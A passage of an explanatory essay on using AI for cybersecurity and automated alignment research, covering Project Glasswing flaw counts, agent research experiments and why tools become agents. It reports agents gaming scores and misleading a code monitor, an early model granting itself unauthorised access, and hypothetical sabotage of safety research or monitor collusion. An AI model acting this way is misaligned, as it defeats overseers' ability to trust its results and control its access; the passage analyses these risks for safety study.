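General-purpose models soon overtook these specialised systems. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic (2026) gave the model to selected defenders, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, in a programme called Project Glasswing, and did not release it to the public.

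Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, mostly in their own software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as an earlier model had found in a previous version. Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects, and reviewers checked 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. About 91 per cent were real, but only 62 per cent were as serious as the model had estimated.

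Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count for the open-source search, which includes findings from its other models. The figures below are from 2 November 2026.

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

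Maintainers had therefore patched about 12 per cent of the reported flaws. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went straight to maintainers without an independent check, so some may be wrong. The firms' confirmation rate of 94 per cent, as defined in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), includes duplicates and flaws that the maintainers are unlikely to fix.

The backlog is growing. In June, Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* cited 1,596 reports and 97 patches from the same count. Since then, Anthropic has added about 3,500 reports and maintainers about 530 patches, leaving nearly 4,500 reported flaws without a known patch. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need more than three years to fix them, even with no new reports.

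Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck is more critical. He counted only 217 fixed flaws and 1,654 duplicates in Anthropic's public ledger, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The article also reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 of the 45 reports he received. He found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low in severity. These figures cover only one project, and Stenberg had to check the reports himself.

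Other maintainers have similar problems even when the reports are correct. Security messages to the OpenSSL team, whose software encrypts much of the web's traffic, rose from about nine a month to roughly 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies that fix their own code have moved much faster. Anthropic says users of a product based on Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model available to the public, patched over 2,100 flaws in the product's first three weeks. For these users, having staff to make the fixes probably mattered more than having the strongest model.

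### Whether defenders gain by going first

The ability to find software flaws is dual-use, because attackers can use the same findings. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated multi-step attacks. According to Anthropic, by May 2026 Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete both of the Institute's ranges. In September OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity under its own safety framework, the first of its models to reach that level.

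Anthropic argues that defenders should get access first because other companies will soon have equally capable models, and no company yet has safeguards strong enough to prevent their misuse. If defenders search with such a model before attackers have one, they can fix the flaws that attackers would have found. The maintainers' experience supports this. In May, Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, complained that researchers with the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. These duplicates suggest that an attacker with a similar model would also find many of the flaws that defenders have found.

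Overlap between the flaws found by attackers' and defenders' models matters because an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw. Suppose defenders have fixed 90 per cent of a program's flaws and an attacker finds ten at random. The chance that all ten are already fixed is 0.9^10, or 35 per cent. If the attacker's model tends to find the same flaws as the defenders' model did, so that 99 per cent of its findings are already fixed, the chance rises to 90 per cent.

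The head start must also be longer than the time it takes to install the fixes. About five months passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's classification of Astra. Anthropic says that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average, although this average cannot include the many flaws not yet patched. If users then take another 40 to 90 days, the whole process takes roughly two to three and a half months. A well-run company could finish within the five months, but a hospital that needs 491 days could not.

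A patch can increase the danger for users who are slow to install it, because attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. The Atlantic Council reports that Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working exploits within hours, for about $2,000 each. If developers release patches faster but users don't install them faster, the patches therefore show attackers which flaws to exploit. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, expects attackers to benefit disproportionately in the near term for similar reasons, according to IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026).

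People outside the programme may also gain access to a restricted model. Propelex (2026), a vendor's blog, claims that users of the chat service Discord gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview early on. The claim is unconfirmed, but each additional partner adds people and computers through which access could leak. Keeping the group small reduces that risk but can exclude the organisations that a leaked model would threaten most. Propelex notes that central banks, government agencies and health-care systems were outside the programme.

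Outsiders also find it hard to judge whether the restriction is justified. The security expert Bruce Schneier objected in June that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). Some sceptics call the restricted release marketing. Anthropic publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report, so that people can later check that it did not change the details. The fingerprints do not let anyone judge findings that are still unpublished.

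So far there is little sign of a wave of successful attacks. Garrity told Open Source Security (2026) that the number of flaws attackers exploited did not grow in the first half of 2026, though the number reported rose sharply. But few people had access to the strongest models during those months, so the figures are weak evidence of what will happen once attackers have them. Security companies also learn of some attacks only long afterwards.

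The case for giving defenders access first is fairly strong when they own the code and have the staff to fix it. It is much weaker for volunteer projects and for organisations that install updates slowly. These groups would gain more from people who can check reports, test patches and help with installation than from access to another model that finds flaws. Anthropic has said it will gradually shift its support toward this kind of help. In July the US government started Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports and patches, and several industry groups have started similar work.

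Automating the later steps would save time but require giving agents more autonomy. An agent that patched live systems without approval could close a flaw within minutes, but a faulty patch could stop a hospital's computers. The agent would also need broad permissions, which an intruder could steal or the agent could misuse. IT Brew cites a case in which an early version of Mythos Preview gave itself unauthorised access. A hospital could start by letting an agent install patches on office computers and require approval for medical equipment.

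### Which of these dangers are existential

Most cyberattacks cause damage that a society can recover from. Criminals who shut down a hospital may kill patients, and an attack on a power grid could kill many more, but neither would normally threaten humanity's long-term future. The number of patches in browsers and office software is therefore a poor measure of how much existential risk these models reduce.

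Fixing one flaw in an AI developer's computers or a missile-warning system may do more to reduce existential risk than fixing thousands elsewhere. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue that better information security could limit the spread of powerful AI models, which might make it easier for developers to agree to slow down. Better security could also make it harder for a misaligned model to copy itself out of its developer's computers. False signals in a missile-warning system could contribute to a nuclear war. The organisations that run these systems rarely publish their flaws, so outsiders cannot easily measure progress.

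The same distinction applies in biology. Pandemics feature in discussions of existential risk because the viruses that cause them spread from person to person. Ricin and botulinum toxin can kill many people but do not spread this way. Because the 72 proteins in Wittmann and colleagues' study included toxins as well as single parts of viruses, the 97 per cent detection rate does not measure how often screening would stop someone from building a complete pandemic virus. That also depends on the attacker's laboratory skills and on whether every supplier screens.

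Pathogen screening depends on software security because DNA suppliers run their screening software on ordinary computers. An attacker who broke into them might approve a dangerous order or remove a sequence from the screening database. Suppliers' ordering systems are a small part of the internet's software, so a programme that gives defenders early access to strong models could easily include them.

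## AI systems that do AI safety research

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what their developers intend, a problem that better forecasts, treaties and pathogen screening would not solve. A leading proposal is to have AI systems do much of this research. The case for prioritizing this use of AI is that if AI speeds up the development of new models while safety research continues at human speed, developers may build dangerous systems before anyone knows how to make them safe. AI companies already use their models to help build better ones.

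### Two feedback loops

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety* (2025), describes the problem as a race between two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, AI systems help develop more capable systems, which do the same in turn. In the safety loop, people use systems they can already control to improve safety, which lets them safely use more capable systems that do better safety work. Carlsmith wants the safety loop to outpace the capabilities loop or help people restrain it.

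Suppose developers working without AI would need four years to reach a dangerous level of capability, and safety researchers would need three years to prepare for it. If AI makes capabilities work four times as fast and leaves safety work unchanged, developers reach that level after one year, while the preparation still takes three. Safety work would have to go three times as fast to finish in time. If developers also paused for a year, it would need to go only 1.5 times as fast.

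Carlsmith considers automated alignment research the most important use of AI in the safety loop. AI systems could also estimate how dangerous a new model is, secure computers that a rogue system might break into, or help rival developers agree to slow down.

He hopes for a period, which he calls the "sweet spot", when AI systems are capable enough to improve safety enormously but cannot take control from humanity, given the precautions people have taken. If developers can slow down only briefly, it may be best to do so during this period, because AI systems could do a great deal of safety work in the time gained. The systems would be less useful during an earlier slowdown, and by the time of a later one, people would depend on the systems choosing not to take over.

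Carlsmith is unsure that there will be a period when AI systems are useful for safety research but not yet dangerous. They might become dangerous first, or progress might be so fast that the period is too short to matter. He also acknowledges that if the plan is to race ahead and brake at the last moment, people may doubt that anyone will brake.

Carlsmith quotes a group of critics who say it is an "ordering error" to use AI for alignment research, because developers would need to solve alignment before they could safely rely on AI systems for that research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith replies that these systems only need to match top human experts, and that aligning them should be no harder than aligning a superintelligence, and probably much easier. People would still have to align these systems themselves or with help from weaker AI systems.

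### What agents do in the research process

Two experiments gave agents nearly the whole research process. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents were assigned to train small models to score better on safety tests. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), agents were given the research questions of unpublished papers and were asked to write their own papers. The main runs of both experiments used Claude Opus 4.8.

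| Step | What a question-answering tool can do | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | List ideas and explain them | Searched the literature and chose an idea |
| Implement | Write code for a person to use | Wrote and corrected the code |
| Run | Suggest settings to the person who starts the run | Started and managed the training runs |
| Measure | Analyse results that a person supplies | Sent models to an automatic scorer, or designed their own tests |
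| Judge | Give an opinion on what the results mean | Decided what to try next and when to stop |

A tool can help with every step, but a person has to run the experiment and give the tool the results. Chen and colleagues' agents tried roughly 150 methods for each safety problem. If a person spent 15 minutes setting up each trial, the setup would take 37.5 hours per problem, about one working week, and about ten weeks for all 1,601 methods in the study. The agents needed at most two days for each problem, and several agents could work at once.

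### Training models to fix ten safety failures

Chen and colleagues, working through a fellowship programme at Anthropic, chose ten failures that existing tests can measure, including sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), deception, privacy violations, power-seeking, and obeying disguised harmful requests. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an earlier system that had already reduced several such failures with little human help. Chen and colleagues tested more failures and compared the agents with human researchers.

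Their system worked on one failure at a time:

1. Four agents surveyed the published research on the failure.
2. Five other agents worked in parallel. Each chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any result.
3. A monitoring model checked the code. It rejected methods that used test questions or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
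5. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result where all five agents could see it. The agents then tried something new.

This continued for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped improving.

The score was the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that training closed. If a model's test score goes from b to s, and a perfect score is 1, this share is (s − b)/(1 − b). A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.9 has closed 75 per cent of the gap. Each failure had three to five tests, and Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score than an ordinary average when progress is uneven. For example, a method that closes 80, 80 and 10 per cent of the gap on three tests has an ordinary average of 57 per cent but a geometric mean of 40. If it makes no progress on one test, its overall score is zero. The scoring program also disqualified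 any method that clearly reduced the model's knowledge, mathematical ability or ability to follow instructions.

Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. A high score could mean only that a model had learned to pass those particular tests, so Chen and colleagues added three checks. For all ten failures, models trained with the best-scoring methods beat the untrained model on a test that the agents had never seen. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The trained models behaved better in nearly all comparisons using Petri, a program that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The Petri check is the least biased of the three because Chen and colleagues used the unseen test to choose which methods to examine further.

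The agents mostly improved known methods. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of their proposals were to train the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a variation on published work. Such improvements are still useful, since researchers spend much of their time getting known methods to work.

### The comparison with human ideas

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and Chen and colleagues implemented and scored them in the same way. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, taking an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it. For three of the seven, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities.

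Anthropic does not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers never saw how their ideas performed and could not revise them. The agents could learn from about 150 attempts. Taking the best of that many attempts also inflates the score. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied randomly with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the highest-scoring one would appear about eight points better than it really was.

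Anthropic reports that, on deception, the agents' best methods closed 85 per cent of the gap on average, while the human proposals closed 20 per cent. But this compares the best of many AI attempts with the average of six human ones. Anthropic says that the best AI method for deception performed only 20 per cent better than the best human proposal.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two researchers and nine AI agents tried to train a strong model using answers from a weaker one. This imitates a future in which people supervise systems more capable than themselves. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it reached its full potential. The researchers spent seven days improving four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five further days, at a cost of about $18,000.

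That result suggests that the agents did better not only because people had no chance to revise. But the comparison group had only two people, and the agents' methods did not work reliably in new settings. Their best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, while their second-best made coding performance worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement.

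Cost may be the agents' clearest advantage. Chen and colleagues put the cost of running one agent at about $4 an hour, excluding graphics processors, while they paid researchers $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, and one researcher working for eight hours would cost $1,200. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

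They also tried a task closer to what an AI company would need. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its safety training. Sonnet 5 closed 65 per cent of the gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72 per cent for the released version of Opus 4.8. In this task, however, Petri provided the score that the agent was trying to raise, so Petri was no longer an independent check.

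### When the research question has no score

Kirgis and colleagues tested how agents perform when their attempts cannot be scored automatically. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, so the agents could not look up the answers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting changes in a model's data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and further money for experiments. One of each paper's authors then reviewed the agent's work.

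The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. In a survey Kirgis and colleagues ran beforehand, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered had expected errors that the agents could not resolve. The literature reviews impressed the reviewers, who thought the agents' initial ideas resembled their own early approaches.

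Even so, they rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had drawn broad conclusions from small or artificial datasets. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When early experiments failed, the agents narrowed their claims instead of designing a better experiment or starting again. They stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent, and both papers exceeded the page limit.

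The agents revised their paper in about fifteen rounds, but an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper never recommended accepting it. The reviewer identified many of the faults that the human reviewers later criticised, but listed them among minor complaints. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside reviewing programs.

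Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two tasks with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw many of the same faults, but their sample is still very small. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, might have preferred their own approaches, and were co-authors of the evaluation. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some members of the core team were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They plan to test newer models.

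The results of the two experiments are fairly consistent with each other. An agent with an automatic score can make many mediocre attempts and keep the best, whereas an agent without one has to recognise for itself that an approach is failing, and Kirgis and colleagues' agents did this badly. The tasks also differed, since writing a publishable paper is a higher standard than improving a small model. But both experiments used Claude Opus 4.8, so the different results cannot be due to different underlying models.

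### Errors that reviewers may miss

The most important question in alignment is how a system would behave if it had a real chance to do serious harm. There is no automatic score for this, because developers cannot safely give the system that chance. They have to judge from indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research could make a dangerous system look safe even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone. They distinguish crisp tasks, where experts can agree on whether an answer is correct, from fuzzy tasks, which require judgement. On some fuzzy tasks, people consistently err in the same direction. Training a system to win human approval on those tasks teaches it to make the mistakes that people fail to notice.

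Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect AI errors to be harder to catch than human ones. AI systems may make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. Agents also produce so much work that reviewers may rush. Copies of one model share training and assumptions, so many studies may contain the same error.

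When safety studies share an assumption, their combined evidence can look far stronger than it is. Suppose ten studies all find that a new model is safe, and each would have a 20 per cent chance of finding this if the model were dangerous. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten would miss a dangerous model is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. But suppose all ten depend on the same theory of how models behave, which has a 5 per cent chance of being false, and all ten would miss the danger if it were. The chance is then at least one in 20. Another hundred studies based on the same theory would not reduce it below that.

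In most sciences, later work eventually exposes errors. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment research can rely on this, because a company might deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

Carlsmith is more optimistic about research that people can check with experiments or formal proofs. He points out that scientists have a good record of evaluating experimental work. Agents could do a huge amount of this work, including experiments on how to supervise AI systems and detect deception. Better supervision would help people automate the more conceptual work. He also expects companies to invest in solving the evaluation problem, since it makes many profitable kinds of work harder to automate.

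His argument justifies automating work like Chen and colleagues' now. It is less reassuring about the final decision to deploy a system, because someone still has to judge whether the experiments cover the situations that matter. Chen and colleagues accept a similar limit. They originally claimed in their title that automated researchers can "reliably" mitigate alignment failures, but later limited the claim to "well-characterized" failures. An agent may have no test to improve on if a failure is new or very rare.

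One proposed solution is to break a difficult judgement into easier questions, for example by having two AI systems debate a claim while a person decides the point on which the claim depends. Bowkis and colleagues think this could help but say that existing methods do not handle shared errors well. They suggest having one team hide mistakes in a collection of AI-written papers and another team search for them, to learn which kinds of error reviewers miss. AI reviewers also need testing on good papers. The reviewer in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment correctly rejected every draft, but this does not show whether it could recognise a good paper.

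### If the AI researcher is misaligned

A misaligned system might deliberately do worse safety research than it could, because good research might lead people to correct or replace it. Carlsmith calls this differential sabotage, since the system would still do its best on other work. It could insert a subtle error, or it could hold back its best ideas, which people might mistake for a lack of ability.

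Chen and colleagues also looked for a milder form of misconduct, cheating to get a higher score. Their monitoring found it in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Ten cases involved training data that imitated a test, and eight involved attempts to mislead the monitor that approved the code. Some cases fell into more than one group. They excluded all of these, and none was the method they reported for any failure.

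The agents usually revealed what they were doing in their written reasoning, which made them easier to catch. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor found most of the cheating but warns that this may not hold for future models. Another weakness is that the monitor was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may overlook the same things the agents do. If the model were misaligned, the monitor might also help them.

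Researchers can test a monitor by telling a model to sabotage some work and counting how often the monitor detects the sabotage. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of attempts would almost certainly expose a system that sabotages dozens of studies. But a system that needed only one well-placed error would go undetected one time in ten, and perhaps more often if real sabotage were subtler than the test cases.

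Developers can also reduce the harm an agent could do by limiting what it can access. An agent that trains a small model in a closed environment can do little damage, but one that writes training data for a company's next major model, as Claude Sonnet 5 did for an unreleased version of Opus, could influence its successor. Developers could let agents search for methods on small models and require people to approve any method before it is used on a large one.

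### Faster safety research and faster AI

Most of the skills that AI systems need for safety research can also be used to make models more capable. Chen and colleagues' agents could try to improve a model's mathematical ability if someone replaced the safety tests with mathematics tests. Agents already do something very similar in PostTrainBench, a benchmark that Kirgis and colleagues list. This is the most direct form of the spillover problem, which Carlsmith includes among his concerns.

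Automation may help capabilities research more than safety research, because capabilities results are easier to score. Chen and colleagues expect some serious alignment failures to appear only when an agent works for days. In 48 hours, one graphics processor can complete up to 96 half-hour trials, but it cannot finish a three-day trial of such an agent.

Carlsmith argues that companies will use AI for capabilities research anyway, so refusing to use it for safety would only leave safety further behind. This is a good reason for safety researchers to use existing agents, but a weaker reason to build better general research agents, since those could speed up capabilities research as well as safety research. Developing new safety tests seems more worthwhile, because agents can only improve what someone has found a way to measure.

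Figures from OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that agents already do a large part of the companies' routine research work. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic reports that Claude writes 80 per cent of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

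No outside body has confirmed these figures, which measure how much work the companies delegate rather than how much faster their research goes. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* similarly notes that OpenAI's count of agent workdays does not show how many researchers the agents could replace. At Anthropic, people now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it. The company compares this to Amdahl's law, which gives the overall speedup when only one part of a process gets faster. If that part takes a share f of the total time and becomes k times as fast, the whole process becomes 1/((1 − f) + f/k) times as fast. For example, if writing code takes 40 per cent of a project's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the project goes only about 1.6 times as fast. Even instant coding could not double the project's speed unless coding had taken at least half of the time.

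These figures also do not measure how much of the delegated work was safety research. When OpenAI published its account, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that faster AI progress was creating new dangers. He called on companies to slow down voluntarily and supported mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

### Whether a tool would be enough

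If a system that only answers questions could do most of the useful work, developers could avoid some of the dangers of autonomous researchers. Bengio and colleagues propose the Scientist AI partly as a research aid of this kind. The claim that such a system would be enough has not been tested. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Kirgis and colleagues compared agents with people using a tool based on the same model.

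Their results give some support to each side. Kirgis and colleagues' agents produced sensible ideas and good literature reviews, which a tool could also supply, but failed at judgements that a person using a tool would have made. A researcher who read the AI reviewer's criticisms might have abandoned the weak approach on the second day. Chen and colleagues' agents succeeded largely because they could try many methods without waiting for anyone. A scaffold could give a tool the same speed, but it would turn the tool into an agent.

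A direct test would give one group of researchers a question-answering system and another group agents built on the same model. Both groups would work on the same safety failures with the same budget, and could revise their methods. Separate reviewers could judge the results without knowing which group produced them. The test should include a question that has no automatic score, because human judgement is likely to matter most there.

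## Why tools are turned into agents

A research team can turn a question-answering system into an agent by adding a scaffold that lets it run its own experiments. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that people will keep making this change in almost every field. The essay first appeared in 2016 as a reply to proposals like Karnofsky's, and Gwern has revised it since. Gwern argues that agents are worth more because they act without waiting for people, and that they become more capable because they choose their own data, computations and experiments.

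### The cost of waiting for a person

The first argument applies Amdahl's law to human approval. As the rest of the system gets faster, the person accounts for more of the total time, so the pressure to remove that person grows. Suppose a person takes five minutes to approve each step:

| System's time per step | Time with approval | Speed gain from dropping approval |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 65 minutes | 1.08 times |
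| 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 2 times |
| 30 seconds | 5.5 minutes | 11 times |

An owner might drop the check to work eleven times as fast, even if they would never do so for an 8 per cent gain. But speed matters much less where events happen slowly, as in the earlier example of a secret missile force.

Gwern also assumes that people eventually stop improving the result. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders, but later they mainly picked among its suggestions. By about 2007, teams were losing games through human mistakes, including slips of the mouse. Chess suits this argument unusually well because every game has a clear result and a program can play millions of them. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, agents persisted with weak research that a human expert would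 probably have abandoned. Nobody has enough results from rare disasters to show that human checks are useless there.

A third premise is that buyers want outcomes, but a tool gives them only information. Drivers, for example, want to reach their destination, and directions only help them get there. Gwern's best commercial example is YouTube, which replaced a system that predicted what people would watch next with one trained with reinforcement learning to account for the later effects of each recommendation. One of the new system's developers called it YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years and said it could "lead the users toward a different state". The change was valuable to YouTube, but users may not have wanted to be led there.

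The buyer's interest can also differ from everyone else's when an agent fails. In 2012, faulty trading software cost Knight Capital more than $400 million in under an hour. Gwern uses the case to show that high-speed traders cannot have many people in the loop, so nobody can step in quickly when something goes wrong. Knight Capital bore most of that loss, which gave other firms a reason to be careful. A company whose agent contributed to an existential catastrophe would impose almost all of the loss on other people. Companies will therefore tend to use more autonomy than is good for society, especially where the possible harm is greatest.

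### Learning by choosing what to test

Gwern's second argument relies on the fact that some data are far more informative than others. Suppose a chemical is toxic above some threshold, and a laboratory can test any of 1,024 doses. A system that picks each test by halving the remaining range finds the threshold in at most ten tests. If the laboratory tested doses in random order, it would need about 680 tests on average to find the two doses on either side of the threshold.

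Gwern finds similar choices at every level of an AI system. A neural network can choose which parts of a text to focus on (called attention) and how long to work on a hard problem. A training program can choose the most useful examples, and another program can choose the network's design. AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, then played against itself. Self-play let it explore positions that never appear in human games and took it from professional to superhuman strength.

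Gwern also gives what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, so it can do whatever the tool does. He acknowledges that this assumes enough data for the agent to learn when acting is pointless, and that agents are harder to build and can need much more computing power to train. The proof compares the best possible systems of each kind, so a developer with a fixed budget might still build a better tool than agent.

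A bigger problem is that Gwern uses "action" very broadly. A program that chooses which words in a document to focus on affects nothing outside its own calculation, and it is still a tool in the field's usual sense. Most of his examples are internal actions like this. They show that capable systems make many choices while computing an answer, but not that the systems must send messages or spend money. Even AlphaGo acted only on a simulated board, and its owner could use the trained program just to suggest moves.

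The argument does apply to outside actions when no existing data contain the answer. Gwern's example is a robot arm learning to grip. Random movements would almost never grip anything, so a system would learn very little from a record of them. It has to try its best guess, see what happens and try again. Some biological and engineering research also requires this kind of trial and error.

In forecasting, a system can gain much from making its own choices, even without such powers. Alur and colleagues' forecaster did better when it chose its own searches, which required only permission to read.

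### Bounded services and general predictors

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes the most developed alternative to a general agent, which he calls comprehensive AI services. This is a large collection of systems that each do a bounded task with limited time and resources, and that together can do whatever a general agent could. In planning a vaccine factory, for example, one service could search the literature, another propose a process, a third estimate costs and a fourth look for safety faults. People would choose among the results, and no service would need a long-term goal of its own.

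Bostrom had objected, in a passage that Gwern quotes, that a modern economy contains too many tasks for anyone to write special software for each, and that the tasks would change before the work was finished. Drexler answers that AI can also provide the service of developing new services. This makes broad coverage plausible, but someone or something still has to coordinate the services. If people do it, they become the slow step again, and a system that does it begins to resemble an agent. Drexler's approach would still limit what each part can do and let one service check another, although the checks would be weaker if every service ran on the same model and shared its mistakes.

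The computer scientist Boaz Barak disputes Gwern's second argument. He accepts that agents are useful and that people will build them. But he thinks most of a system's intelligence comes from learning to predict a fixed body of data, because this turns computing power into ability more efficiently than reinforcement learning does. By his account, 99.9 per cent of the computation behind GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, went into the part that predicts text, and the rest went into a light "adapter" that made the predictor useful as a chatbot.

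That figure describes a model from 2022, and companies have since used much more reinforcement learning. Even if Barak is right about where the intelligence comes from, his figure gives little reason to expect people to stop at the predictor. If the adapter takes only a thousandth of the computation, anyone who controls the predictor can turn it into an agent with little extra computation.

### How a model becomes an agent

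The change may not require any new training. Suppose the health agency from the earlier example has a model that recommends messages to hospitals:

1. An official reads a recommended message, copies it into an email and sends it. The system is a tool.
2. A programmer connects the model to the email system, so that the message goes out as soon as the official clicks a button. The system has gained an affordance.
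3. The program adds each hospital's reply to the model's next prompt and asks what to do next. The results of its actions now feed back to the model, so it can pursue a goal over many steps.
4. The agency changes a setting so that routine messages no longer need a click.

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build these systems, treats autonomy as something an operator can adjust for each task. It describes three common settings for the last step. A scaffold can ask for approval before every consequential action, let the agent act and show a person the results, or let it run until it meets a warning sign such as an irreversible operation. The model is the same in all three, and moving from the first setting to the third may take minutes. As Armstrong pointed out, the tool itself might even recommend the change.

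### When approval becomes a bottleneck

Software companies went through this change first. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their output within a year. He measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before accepting.

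Among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, the average developer was producing 2.09 times as many pull requests by April 2026 as in early 2025. AI may have caused only part of this increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, adjusting for changes that affected everyone, and their main estimate was a 1.46-fold increase. Other statistical methods gave smaller and less certain effects. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so an ordinary company would probably gain less.

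The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, partly because it had more developers, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as much to check.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

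Given these shares and the growth in volume, roughly nine times as many pull requests went through without human review. The people who still reviewed changes mostly approved them without comment.

He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. For example, developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes. But this measure would miss a security flaw that nobody had noticed, and ten months is too short to learn much about rare, severe failures. The company's managers would have seen more output and no obvious damage, which gave them little reason to bring back the reviewers. Some developers reject human review altogether. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction from the software company StrongDM: "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

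Asking people to approve more actions can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500. If the reviewer has an hour a day, they can spend 12 minutes on each of the five actions, but only about seven seconds on each of the 500. Sending five is safer only if the guard picks the ones that most need review.

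Users often respond to frequent requests for permission by approving everything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not make clear what the action would do. An attacker could exploit the same habit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers or to show them harmless-looking summaries.

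A sensible response is to save people's attention for the actions that matter most. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) recommends allowing low-risk actions automatically, requiring approval for risky ones, and prohibiting some altogether. It also recommends letting users undo an agent's actions, so that they do not have to catch every mistake beforehand. Only 20 per cent of the developers it studied logged or audited their agents' actions, so many would struggle to find out what needed undoing. Nobody can undo the release of a pathogen or the launch of a missile, so such actions need a careful human decision, however long it takes.

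### How far the change has gone

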